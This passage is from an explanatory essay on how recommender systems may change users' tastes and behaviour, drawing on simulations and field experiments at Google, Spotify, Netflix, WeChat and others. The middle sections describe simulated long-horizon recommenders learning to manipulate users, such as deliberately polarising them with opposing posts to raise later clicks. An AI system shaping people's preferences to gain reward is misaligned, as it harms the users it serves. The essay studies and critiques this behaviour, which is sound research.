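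Suppose a new version lowers the click rate by 2 percentage points but makes users more responsive to everything, so that each day of exposure raises their click rate by half a point from the next day on. Over a seven-day test, the added responsiveness averages 1.5 points, so the new version loses by 0.5 points. Over nine days, the versions tie. Over 14 days, the added responsiveness averages 3.25 points, so the new version wins by 1.25 points and the company launches it, even though no learner was told to look more than one step ahead.

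A test can also favour a version that drives away users who rarely click. In the earlier example of a site that loses the less keen half of its readers, the click rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent. But if each reader on the site sees one item, clicks per 100 original readers fall from 50 to 40. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) warns that clicks per active user can hide a decline in total engagement for this reason. Counting clicks for everyone originally assigned to the group, including those who leave, avoids the problem.

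Several things make A/B testing a weaker outer loop than population-based training:

- Tests are usually short. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes typical tests of one or several weeks, and Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, say that companies often rely on short-term results to launch changes meant to last much longer. A change in users that takes months to pay off would earn no credit.
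- The mix of users takes time to change. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) presents a model in which an early test can point the wrong way because the new version still serves the people that the old one retained.
- A company usually compares a few versions that engineers designed, whereas the failures in the unit tests were most common with large populations and frequent selection.
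- The effects are often small, as in Kuaishou's test in Brazil, and any part of such a gain that came from changes in users would be hard to tell from noise.
- People review the results and can reject a winner. They need to notice the change in users to do so, and a rise in engagement looks the same whatever caused it.

Some tests measure outcomes over longer periods. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) reports an experiment tracking how much people listened to a recommended show in the 60 days after the recommendation. Median listening time was more than 80 per cent higher for a personalised policy that aimed at long-term listening than for the control. The policy may have found shows that suited people better or shows that were more habit-forming, and listening time does not distinguish the two. Huang and colleagues instead estimate long-term effects from short tests,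 using data from two experiments on the Chinese social network WeChat with more than a million users each. These methods help companies avoid versions that do well for a week and then drive people away. They also lengthen the period over which the outer loop measures results, so a version could get more credit for gradual changes in its users.

A company could instead reassign every user to a random version each day, which would resemble context swapping. In the example above, users who had become more responsive would then be equally common in both groups, and the new version would lose by its immediate disadvantage of 2 points, however long the test ran. Daily reassignment would also prevent the test from measuring effects that build up over time, including harmful ones.

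Daily reassignment would not remove the credit for every change in users, however. In the earlier feed with topics A and B, users click more on B the more they see of it, but their click rate on A stays at 50 per cent. Suppose one version shows only A, the other shows only B, and each user sees one item a day. After eight days, a typical user has seen B four times, and the click rate on B has reached 50 per cent. From then on, the version that shows B gets more clicks, because only that version benefits from the taste it has created, even though both groups contain the same mix of people.

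## What do simulated recommenders that plan ahead do to their users?

A recommender with a long horizon can gain from changing its users even without an outer loop, because its own objective counts later clicks. Testing whether such a recommender would learn to change them is hard on a live service. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that trying it on real people would raise ethical questions. Carroll and colleagues add that logs cannot show how people would react to a new recommender, and that nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. Both groups trained recommenders on simulated users instead. These simulations show what an algorithm would do if people responded as the simulation's designers assume.

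### A recommender that polarises first

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender sends a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. There are five users, each with a starting probability of clicking on a post from each source:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
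| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The simulation assumes that posts from the other side harden people's views. When a left-wing user receives a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. Right-wing users respond to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists' preferences never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media often increased polarisation. They capped the click probabilities at 0.75 so that nobody would click on everything from their own side.

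The recommender gets a reward of 1 for each click. Its discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last post is worth 97 per cent as much as a click on the first. Its only information is how many posts it has sent from each source and how many of them the user clicked on, so it has to infer the user's politics from those counts. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with basic Q-learning instead of the neural-network version that is more practical at industrial scale. The basic version provably converges to the best policy, whereas a neural network might settle on a harmless policy because it had missed one that earned more reward.

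With left-wing users, the trained recommender goes through three phases:

1. For about the first quarter of the session, it mostly sends centrist and left-wing posts and learns from the response.
2. In the second quarter, it mainly sends right-wing posts, which these users rarely click on.
3. In the second half, it mainly sends left-wing posts, which the users now click on more often.

It does the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly shows centrists what they liked at the start. The same phases appeared with users who were not in its training, such as one who clicks on half of all left-wing posts and 5 per cent of the rest.

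A worked example shows how the second phase can increase total clicks. Suppose that each right-wing post raises a strong-left user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by 10 per cent. A recommender that has identified the user's politics and sends 30 left-wing posts can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it sends seven right-wing posts first, it loses 2.1 clicks on those, but the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts rises from 0.4 to the cap of 0.75. The expected total is then 0.7 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18 clicks. A myopic recommender would never send the first right-wing post, because its expected clicks are 0.1, compared with 0.4 for a left-wing post.

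Kasirzadeh and Evans infer from the learned strategy that the recommender exploits user tampering. They do not report the comparison that their definition calls for, with a second recommender trained where recommendations do not change users' preferences. The inference is still convincing, because right-wing posts do badly with left-wing users from the beginning and the recommender sends no polarising run of posts to centrists, whom it cannot influence.

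Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the recommender with a crude baseline that sends random posts for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has the best average so far. The baseline got a similar number of clicks. They think this adds to the concern, because repeated training kept producing the polarising strategy even though a simpler policy did about as well. But the baseline also polarises people. On average, more than three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side, and it gets the extra clicks that result. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a recommender could get as many clicks without changing people's views.

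### What the polarising strategy depends on

The three phases depend on the assumption that opposing posts harden people's views. If opposing posts softened those views, a recommender that planned ahead would have a reason to keep right-wing posts away from left-wing users. If users instead grew keener on whatever they saw, as on the news site that Krueger and colleagues simulated, the recommender would send left-wing posts to strong-left users as soon as it had identified them. A myopic recommender would do the same, so the feed would not reveal whether the recommender was planning ahead.

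The size of the effect also matters. Showing the strong-left user an opposing post at the start of the session loses 0.3 clicks. The recommender recovers this loss over the remaining 29 posts only if the opposing post raises the probability of later clicks by more than about 2.6 per cent. In a 300-post session, 0.25 per cent would be enough. A person sees thousands of posts a year on a real feed, so even a very weak effect could make polarisation increase total clicks, though it would also be much harder for a learner to detect among noisy clicks.

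Kasirzadeh and Evans say their simulation shows that tampering is possible but helps less in understanding what it would look like in practice. They call for tests with more sources, longer sessions, users who also change for outside reasons, and Q-learning with neural networks. As a possible remedy, they suggest using reinforcement learning only for the parts of a system that represent other interested parties, such as content creators. This would remove the learner that plans ahead to get clicks from the user, but a learner that planned on behalf of creators could still get more reward if users became fonder of their work.

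### Scoring a recommender by what it does to preferences

Carroll and colleagues place tastes and items on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the user's taste and the item, which is 1 when they align, 0 at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. All users start with tastes near 130°. At each step, the recommender picks one of six mixes of content, and the user chooses an item from the mix, usually one close to their taste. The user's taste then shifts according to a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users expect later feeds to look like the current one and drift towards tastes that such feeds would satisfy.

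The researchers trained two recommenders with the same algorithm, one with a discount factor of 0, which counts only immediate reward, and the other with 0.99, which also counts future rewards. The one that planned ahead moved users far from where they had started and concentrated them in one region of the circle. The other had a similar but much weaker effect. Because only the discount factor differed, planning caused the additional shift. This is the kind of evidence needed to say that a learner changes people because it gains from doing so.

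Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive to shift users' tastes, and that real settings may differ. They made users' choices less random near 80° and especially near 270°. Users whose tastes are near 270° reliably pick well-matched items, which raises engagement, so a recommender that plans ahead does best by shifting users' tastes there.

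To judge the shifts, they score each item a user picks under the user's current preferences and under two baselines: the user's starting preferences and the "natural" preferences that a random recommender would have produced. They call these baselines "safe shifts", meaning changes that designers trust not to be especially problematic.

Suppose that someone who started at 130° has moved to 270° and picks an item at 270°. The item scores 1 for engagement and −0.77 under the starting preferences. If the person would have drifted to 80° under a random feed, it scores −0.98 under the natural ones, for a total of −0.75. Someone who stayed at 130° and picks an item there gets 1 + 1 + 0.64 = 2.64. The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated users:

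| Recommender | Engagement | Under starting preferences | Under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender gets 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic one. But on average, its users would have been indifferent at the start to the items they pick, and would have disliked them after a period with a random feed. An operator who looked only at engagement would choose this recommender, even though its sum is the lowest in the table.

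The penalised recommenders train on the sum of engagement and the other two scores, equally weighted. The last column reports this same sum, so their high values there show that training succeeded but are not independent evidence that their users were better off. The plots of users' preferences are a better check. Under the penalised long-horizon recommender, preferences stayed closer to both the users' starting preferences and their natural ones.

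In Carroll and colleagues' table, the penalised long-horizon recommender gets 30 per cent less engagement than the unpenalised one, and about 8 per cent less than the plain myopic one. They describe the loss in engagement as slight, but most operators would notice a loss of that size.

Users' preferences still shifted under the penalised long-horizon recommender, and the items they picked also suited their starting preferences (scoring 6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). Kasirzadeh and Evans warn of the same drawback in old preference models.

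### Estimating preferences from logged choices

On a real service, the operator can see what people choose but not what they prefer. Carroll and colleagues show how to estimate preferences from choices, using 7,500 logged sessions of ten choices each from their simulated users:

1. A transformer reads what the user has seen and chosen so far.
2. It outputs a probability distribution over the user's current preferences.
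3. A fixed formula for how people choose, given their preferences, turns this distribution into a forecast of the next choice.
4. Training adjusts the transformer so that the forecasts match the choices that users actually made.

To predict the effect of a new recommender, the model predicts the user's next choice, adds it to their history as if it had happened, and repeats. A variant first estimates a user's starting preferences from their later choices, then predicts how that user's preferences would have developed under a different feed.

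Carroll and colleagues trained long-horizon recommenders entirely on this learned model and then tested them on the simulated users. The penalised recommender had a true sum of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The learned model had estimated 15.15 and 7.17, so it ranked them correctly but gave the harmful, unpenalised recommender more than twice its true sum. Carroll and colleagues note that forecasts can be less accurate when a new recommender produces behaviour very different from the logged data. This is a problem because the recommenders an operator most needs to catch are those that push people into unfamiliar behaviour.

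The method also depends on a fixed formula for how people choose. Estimates held up when the researchers used a somewhat wrong formula, but a bad enough one would give misleading estimates of people's preferences. Nobody can check those preferences directly, so in practice the main sign of a problem is that the method predicts choices poorly.

### Is a random feed a natural baseline?

Carroll and colleagues would ideally ask how people's preferences would develop if they had access to all content, could take all of it in and had full control over how their preferences changed. Nobody is in that position, so they use a random feed as a substitute, although it influences people too. In the simulation, users with a random feed drifted mostly towards the attractor that the recommenders pushed them away from. The "natural" outcome therefore depended partly on where the designers placed the attractors.

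On a real platform, a random feed would also depend on what is in the catalogue. If creators have spent years making the kind of video that earlier recommenders favoured, a random sample would contain a lot of it, so the baseline would include some of the influence it is supposed to exclude.

A taste that someone is glad to have picked up from their feed could score badly under both baselines. Carroll and colleagues say that their metrics don't fully capture what is valuable to users, and describe the mixture of scores as a way to hedge between imperfect definitions. The baselines are useful for identifying recommenders that deserve scrutiny, but they can't show whether a change was bad for the person.

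### Recommenders that move people without planning

Carroll and colleagues' myopic recommender had no incentive to shift its users' preferences, but it still did. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies this kind of drift by modeling a user's interest as changing in response to the feed. It treats the system as degenerate when that interest runs to an extreme. It also distinguishes the echo chamber, in which a user's interests change with repeated exposure, from the filter bubble, in which the system narrows what the user sees.

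Suppose that each click on a topic raises the log-odds that a user will click on it again by 0.1, and each ignored item lowers them by 0.1. A user who clicks 60 per cent of the time gains interest more often than they lose it, so their click rate tends to rise, while a user who starts at 40 per cent drifts towards never clicking. On an average path, the first user's click rate reaches 90 per cent after about 38 items if the recommender always shows their favourite topic, or about 750 if it picks at random among 20 topics.

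This fits the remedy that *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020) draws from Jiang and colleagues' work, random exploration among a large pool of candidates. In the example, random exploration slows the drift but doesn't stop it. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that Jiang and colleagues treat users and items as independent of each other, whereas collaborative filtering relies on the behaviour of similar users. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* analyses feedback loops in matrix factorisation, a common form of collaborative filtering that describes each user and item with a short list of numbers. It warns that a feed could come to show someone mainly objectionable videos, and that the person might end up seeking them out.

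In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated a range of recommenders that learn from behaviour influenced by earlier recommendations. This feedback made users behave more alike, without a corresponding gain in how useful the recommendations were to them.

### Simulated shoppers and listeners

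In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon purchase histories to simulate 24 months of shopping, and retrained the recommender every month. For each purchase, a simulated shopper picks from 20 recommended items with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses for themselves. The recommenders learn to predict purchases and do not plan ahead.

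The main measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if someone buys each of their items equally often and approaches 1 if they buy a few items far more than the rest. Raising the adoption rate from 0 to 1 lowered the average shopper's Gini coefficient by 11 to 35 per cent, so individual purchases became more even. Across all shoppers together, though, most recommenders concentrated purchases on fewer products. Whether shoppers' purchases became more alike depended on the algorithm. LightGCN, which ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items, raised the overlap between shoppers' purchases by as much as 110 per cent, while NeuMF lowered it by as much as 33 per cent.

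Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, added listening records from the music service Last.fm and tracked the measures month by month. At every adoption rate, individual purchases and plays became steadily less even, and the researchers concluded that the apparent gain in individual diversity was "illusory".

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because purchases narrowed even at an adoption rate of 0, where shoppers ignore the recommendations. Something other than the recommender must be narrowing them at that rate. A likely cause is the simulation's rule for independent choices, which draws 40 per cent of the options from generally popular items and another 40 per cent from the shopper's own past purchases.

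The measure can also rise when habits stay the same. If someone buys coffee and one new product every month, the Gini coefficient of their purchases is 0.17 after two months and 0.42 after twelve, because they buy coffee repeatedly and each new product only once.

The recommender's own effect is the difference in results between adoption rates at the same point in time. On Last.fm, listening was clearly more even when users relied more on recommendations, whichever algorithm was used. On Amazon, the differences were small, and some algorithms made purchases slightly less even at intermediate adoption rates.

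With SpectralCF, another of the algorithms, Last.fm users mostly spread their plays more evenly over artists they already listened to, rather than discovering new ones. On Amazon, the same algorithm raised the Gini coefficient for all purchases combined from 0.71 to 0.95 as adoption went from 0 to 1, concentrating nearly all buying on a small set of products. Both simulations track what people buy and play, with no separate variable for what they like, so they can show that consumption converges but not that tastes do.

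## Do real recommenders change what people watch and click?

Logs from a real service, like the simulations of shoppers and listeners, record what people consume but not what they like. Suppose a feed's logs show that its users watched 5 baking clips a week in January and 10 a week in March. Several things could explain the rise:

- Tastes have changed, so people would pick more baking clips from the same selection.
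- Habits have changed. People open the app more often, or at new times of day, and see more of everything.
- The model has learned more about its users and finds baking clips that suit them better, although they like the same things as before.
- The mix of users has changed, because people who ignore baking clips have left or keen bakers have joined.

A randomised experiment controls for seasons and news, which affect both groups alike. It does not by itself separate these four causes, because a new version of a feed can affect behaviour through any of them. Separating them requires an additional design feature, such as showing both groups the same page or stopping the model from updating.

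It also helps to split the count into two parts:

clips watched = clips shown × share of shown clips that people watch

If a feed goes from showing 10 baking clips a week to showing 20, and people watch half of them throughout, they watch more baking because the feed shows more of it. If the feed keeps showing 10 and people go from watching 5 to watching all 10, either their tastes changed or the feed chose better baking clips, and separating the number of clips shown from the share watched can't distinguish between those two explanations.

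Clicks can also change while people work out how a page behaves. *Novelty and Primacy* describes a test on msn.com in which a button that used to open the Outlook.com website opened the Mail app instead. The new version got more clicks at first, but the gap shrank quickly from day to day. The experimenters think many people kept clicking because they expected the old behaviour, and stopped once they understood the change. A learner rewarded for clicks would at first have treated these confused clicks as a sign of interest.

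### Same page, different histories

Some of the clearest evidence that a system changes its users comes from advertising. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's search advertising group, where the three worked, measures changes in people's willingness to click on ads. People who keep seeing poor ads may learn to ignore all ads, while useful ads may lead them to start paying attention.

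If one group stays on a new version for months, its drift from the control group reflects both the change in its users and the direct effect of the new page. The direct effect is often much larger, and it varies with the seasons and with other updates to the system. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for this variation with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

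Google keeps one group of browsers, which it recognises by their cookies, on version B throughout. Every day it also draws a fresh group at random from a large pool that otherwise gets version A, and shows that group version B for the day. Both groups see B on that day, but only the fixed group has been seeing it for weeks. Here are invented figures for a version B that carries more ads of lower quality:

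| Group | Usual version | Version today | Clicks per 100 ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A | A | 5.0 |
| Drawn afresh each day | A | B | 4.0 |
| Fixed | B | B | 3.4 |

The page accounts for the drop from 5.0 to 4.0, and the users' history accounts for the drop from 4.0 to 3.4. An ordinary A/B test would compare the first row with the last and measure only the total drop. Daily reassignment alone would hide effects that build up over time, but comparing the reassigned group with a fixed group shows those effects as they develop. Google can also put both long-running groups on the same version after the test and check whether a difference remains. That is simpler, but it gives no result until the treatment ends, which may take months.

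Hohnhold and colleagues report ten changes to the number of ads and to the way Google ranks them. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had been seeing. The paths roughly followed curves of the form

change after time t = L(1 − e^(−kt))

where L is the eventual change and k is a rate of learning that all ten had in common. If half of the eventual change arrives in the first month, for example, three quarters will have arrived by the end of the second.

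Some people delete their cookies and drop out of the fixed group, which could leave an unusual set of users. Hohnhold and colleagues respond that ad quality reliably predicted the changes they measured, and that it is hard to see why it would predict a bias in which cookies survive. They also checked that stronger treatments had larger effects.

In response to these results, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to how satisfied people are after clicking, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for users and for the business. They also used their findings to define the objective by which Google judges its experiments, so the company's outer loop favors versions that leave people more willing to click on ads, which in this case meant fewer and better ads.

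The method would give a less clear answer on a personalised feed, where a gap between the fixed and fresh groups could come from differences in the people or in the model's records of them.

### A reminder to go to bed

In one experiment, the model's records of users probably mattered more than any change in the users themselves. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign that ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded clips, most under 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the clips' ranking scores for a random 10 per cent of its users. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000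 from the rest.

About 18 per cent of the boosted group got a reminder, against 2 per cent of the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the boosted group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Most of the boosted group never saw a reminder, so the effect on those who did must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93 per cent among people who got a reminder because of the boost. The boost placed at most one clip in a feed of about 400 a day, and Luo and colleagues call the effects unusually large for such a small change.

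Late-night use stayed between 3.6 and 6.9 per cent above the control group for eight weeks after the campaign ended, and total use stayed about 1 per cent above it for six weeks.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to what they call forced exploration. They suggest that the recommender had been showing too little celebrity content to some people who would have enjoyed it, so it received too few reactions to correct the mistake, like a bandit that drops a good article too early. The boost produced the missing reactions, and the recommender used them after the boost ended.

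Several findings fit this account:

- The mix of recommendations changed and stayed changed. Over the following eight weeks, the share of gaming clips was 3.9 per cent higher than in the control group and the share of anime 2.5 per cent higher, while books fell by 2.4 per cent and cars by 1.8 per cent. Topics that celebrity fans also tend to watch gained the most.
- People watched a larger share of the clips they were shown in nearly every category. If the reminders had worked as advertising for celebrities, this rise should have been greatest in related categories, but it was spread widely. Luo and colleagues infer that the recommender got better at choosing clips within each category.
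- Watching of live streams, which the boosted ranking does not control, did not change.
- Neither did the behaviour of people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m.

Boosted and control users share most of the model, so a lasting difference between them has to come from what the system stores about each person, such as their embedding or recent history, or from the people themselves. Any learning that spread to the control group through the shared parts would make the measured effect too small.

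Other findings fit less well. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6 per cent in the weeks after the campaign, far less than gaming. If the recommender had learned that these people liked celebrities, celebrity entertainment should have been among the categories that gained most. Celebrity recommendations rose most for people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, as Luo and colleagues' theory predicts, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

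Habit is a serious alternative explanation, since people who stayed up watching for a week may have kept doing so. Luo and colleagues argue that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns, not rearrange 38 categories of content. But if people watch different things at 3 a.m. than at lunchtime, a habit of late viewing would change the mix of categories by itself.

Separate evidence suggests that social media use is habit-forming. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave people temporary incentives to use social media less, and their use stayed lower after the incentives ended. Habit is the natural explanation because the incentives acted on people directly, but feeds that had adjusted to less active users may also have contributed.

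Model learning is still the best single explanation of the Chinese campaign, because the lasting change in the mix of recommendations closely follows the relationships between topics. If so, the campaign's main effect was that users retrained the recommender, with less change in the users themselves. The experiment did not measure tastes separately, so it can't rule out that some people came to like new things.

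### Newcomers to podcasts

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a Spotify experiment on 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries, from 18 April to 2 May 2019. None had ever played or followed a podcast on the service. All saw a shelf of ten podcasts to try, near the top of the app's home page. For the half in the treatment group, a neural network chose the ten from each person's music listening and demographic details. The control group saw the most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country. Spotify chose both sets from data collected before the test and did not update them during it, which rules out one of the four explanations.

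The personalised shelf raised podcast streams per user by 28.9 per cent. Almost all of the rise came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast, while those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer. The listeners with the shelf were therefore a different mix of people from the listeners without it, and simply comparing how much the two groups listened would confuse the effect of the shelf with the change in who was listening.

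This matters for the experiment's main finding, which concerns variety. Holtz and colleagues measured the variety of each person's listening by its entropy over podcast categories:

entropy = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …)

where s₁ is the share of streams that went to the first category, and so on. Someone who listens only to comedy scores 0, and someone who splits their streams evenly between comedy and sport scores 0.69. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5 per cent lower with the personalised shelf. To allow for the change in who was listening, the researchers estimated the effect separately for people who would have listened either way, and found a drop of 0.07. So the narrowing was not only a matter of user mix. It may partly reflect labelling, though. A podcast with two category tags counts half towards each, so a shift to podcasts with fewer tags would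 lower entropy even if people's interests were just as wide.

Listeners also became less alike, with a measure of how far each person's listening differs from the average rising by about 6 per cent. The personalised shelf sent the heavy-metal fan and the jazz fan to different programmes, instead of the similar ones that a shelf of national favourites sends everyone to.

Holtz and colleagues also looked at podcast streams that began outside the home page, such as in search or the user's own library. These rose by 10.5 per cent, and their average entropy was 3.3 per cent lower. The researchers suggest that recommendations might therefore affect people's preferences. A simpler explanation is that people were returning to podcasts they had found on the shelf. The shelf disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast, so they had to reach further episodes some other way. They may have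 learned that they liked a programme without acquiring a new taste.

Other field experiments have found conflicting effects on variety. Holtz and colleagues cite two. In one, on a news website, personalisation reduced the variety of what each person read, even in sections that were not personalised. In the other, on product sales, recommendations left individual variety the same or raised it, but made buyers as a whole more alike. Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in algorithms, settings and measures of variety.

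Narrower listening may not be good for the operator either. In earlier observational data from Spotify, people with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. If variety is the cause, a recommender rewarded only for streams over two weeks could lose listeners later, which the two-week test could not measure.

### Taking the personalisation away

If a feed has built up someone's taste for a type of post, the taste might fade once the feed stops showing it. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) tested what happens when personalisation stops on TipTop (a pseudonym), an Indian platform similar to TikTok with about 200 million users. From February to the end of 2023, the platform replaced the embeddings of 2 million randomly chosen users with random numbers, so their feeds no longer reflected what they had watched or shared. Another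 6 million users kept the usual feed. Kalra analysed about 232,000 active users who read Hindi.

The analysis concentrates on "toxic" posts, which an automatic classifier rates as rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a discussion. Most of the toxic political posts on the platform targeted India's Muslim minority. These were the effects over the first month:

| Measure | Usual feed | Change with random feed |
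|---|---|---|
| Time on the platform | Nearly 7 hours | −35% |
| Posts viewed | About 250 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 19 | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | | −20% |
| Toxic shares per toxic view | | +18% |

People shared less toxic material because they saw less of it, but sharing fell less than viewing did. Kalra concludes that people seek out the posts they like even when the feed stops showing them. Users did search more often, but posts found by search made up only 0.01 per cent of those viewed, so most of the change must have come from how people chose among the posts in front of them.

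The sharing rate can also rise without users making any extra effort. In Kalra's example, someone sees five toxic posts and shares two, then later sees two and shares one. The rate rises from 40 to 50 per cent, but the person may just want to share the best one or two posts of the day, whatever the feed offers. On either interpretation, users' interest in toxic posts had not faded.

Kalra sorted users into fifths by how much toxic content they had seen before the experiment. In the top fifth, people given the random feed saw 49 per cent fewer toxic posts than similar people with the usual feed, and cut their overall viewing by 23 per cent. They shared 34 per cent fewer toxic posts, but a larger proportion of the ones they saw. In a survey, they reported spending more time on other apps. In the bottom fifth, the random feed raised the number of toxic posts a person saw from about 10 to 13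 a month, but these people didn't share more of them, so a month of additional exposure was not enough to create a taste for toxic content. A later survey found no detectable difference in political attitudes between the treated and control groups.

Kalra explains the results with a model in which users have fixed preferences, and estimates from it that a 1 per cent cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing by only 0.16 per cent. That estimate isn't further evidence that preferences are fixed, because the model assumes they are. The experimental results support only the weaker conclusion that the tastes people brought to the experiment mostly survived a month without reinforcement. The feed could still have helped form those tastes over the previous year or two, since removing it mainly tests how long its influence lasts.

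The sleep reminders in the Chinese campaign probably increased use by giving the recommender better information about its users, whereas TipTop's experiment sharply reduced use by removing the information its recommender had. Both results are what one would expect if people have stable tastes and respond to how well a feed serves them.

### Improving the recommender

Critics accuse recommenders of two opposite effects, confining each person to a niche and pushing everyone towards the same hits. Luo and colleagues list a 2023 paper by Liu and Cong among works arguing that algorithms narrow people's interests and favour blockbusters. The simulated Amazon shoppers also tended to concentrate on fewer products when they relied on recommendations.

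Popular titles' share of viewing on Netflix fell as the recommender improved. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a test on 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days, from February to April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it stood before the test. The other group got every improvement that Netflix released during the test, such as new model designs and different weights for plays and ratings in the training data. Netflix employed all the researchers.

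The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures concentration as the sum of the squared shares of all titles. If four titles each get a quarter of all plays, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and if two titles get half each, it is 0.5. The improvements lowered the index by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and by 1.2 per cent for plays. Recommendations and plays shifted from the top 5 per cent of titles mainly to other titles in the more popular half of the catalogue, and the less popular half gained very little.

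People also spent 0.37 per cent more hours watching and played 1.2 per cent more distinct titles. They watched more titles for at least 30 minutes, but these made up a slightly smaller share of the titles they started. Aridor and colleagues suggest that people liked the extra titles a little less and would not have found them with the older recommender.

Their explanation is that a recommender with little data about a title tends to fall back on popular ones, while a better algorithm can work out who will like a moderately popular title from fewer plays. Hits gain little because they already reach the people who want them, and obscure titles still have too few plays to learn from. This explanation assumes that viewers' tastes stay the same, which the experiment doesn't test, but none of its results requires a change in taste. What people played shifted much less than what Netflix recommended,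 which suggests that viewers kept following their own preferences.

The effect on viewing held steady or grew over the 60 days. Netflix kept adding improvements for the treated group, so the growth does not show that viewers were adapting to the recommendations.

Better selection can even lead people to more unfamiliar material while showing them less of it. Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, randomly divided 2,141,267 users of an article feed on the Chinese social network WeChat into three groups for two weeks. One group got articles chosen by an algorithm, another got articles their contacts had shared, and the third got shared articles without seeing which contacts had endorsed them. An article counted as unfamiliar if the person had not clicked on anything about its topic in the previous month.

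The algorithm showed people slightly fewer unfamiliar articles than their contacts did. But unfamiliar articles made up a larger share of clicks with the algorithm, by 2.8 per cent compared with shared articles that carried no endorsements. In all three groups, people preferred topics they already knew. The odds of a click on an unfamiliar article were about half those for a familiar one, so if a familiar article had a 10 per cent chance of a click, an otherwise similar unfamiliar one would have about a 5.4 per cent chance.

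The algorithm weakened this preference without removing it. It probably did so by choosing which unfamiliar articles to show, since a person who never reads about gardening may still click on the one gardening article that suits them. When the contacts' articles ran out, WeChat filled the feed with algorithmic ones, so the comparison probably understates the difference. Two weeks of clicks can't show whether people went on to follow the new topics, which would be better evidence of a change in interests.

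### The experiments side by side

The last column lists the cause that best fits each experiment. Only the Google experiment compared people with different histories on the same version, and it studied ads.

| Study | What changed | For how long | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hohnhold and colleagues, Google | Willingness to click on search ads | Built up over studies of about three months, then levelled off | Users learned what to expect from ads |
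| Luo and colleagues, Chinese video platform | Late-night use up 14.75%, total use up 2.18% | Late-night use for eight weeks after the campaign, total use for six | Model learning, perhaps with some habit |
| Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, social media | Lower use after temporary incentives | Beyond the end of the incentives | Habit |
| Holtz and colleagues, Spotify | Podcast streams up 28.9%, less variety per listener | Measured over two weeks | Better matching, which also brought in new listeners |
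| Kalra, TipTop | Time down 35%, toxic posts viewed down 27% and shared down 20% | Measured over the first month of a longer test | A worse match to tastes that stayed much the same |
| Aridor and colleagues, Netflix | Concentration of plays down 1.2%, viewing hours up 0.37% | 60 days | A better-informed model |
| Huang and colleagues, WeChat | More of the clicks went to unfamiliar topics | Measured over two weeks | Better selection of unfamiliar articles |

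## Do real feeds change what people believe?

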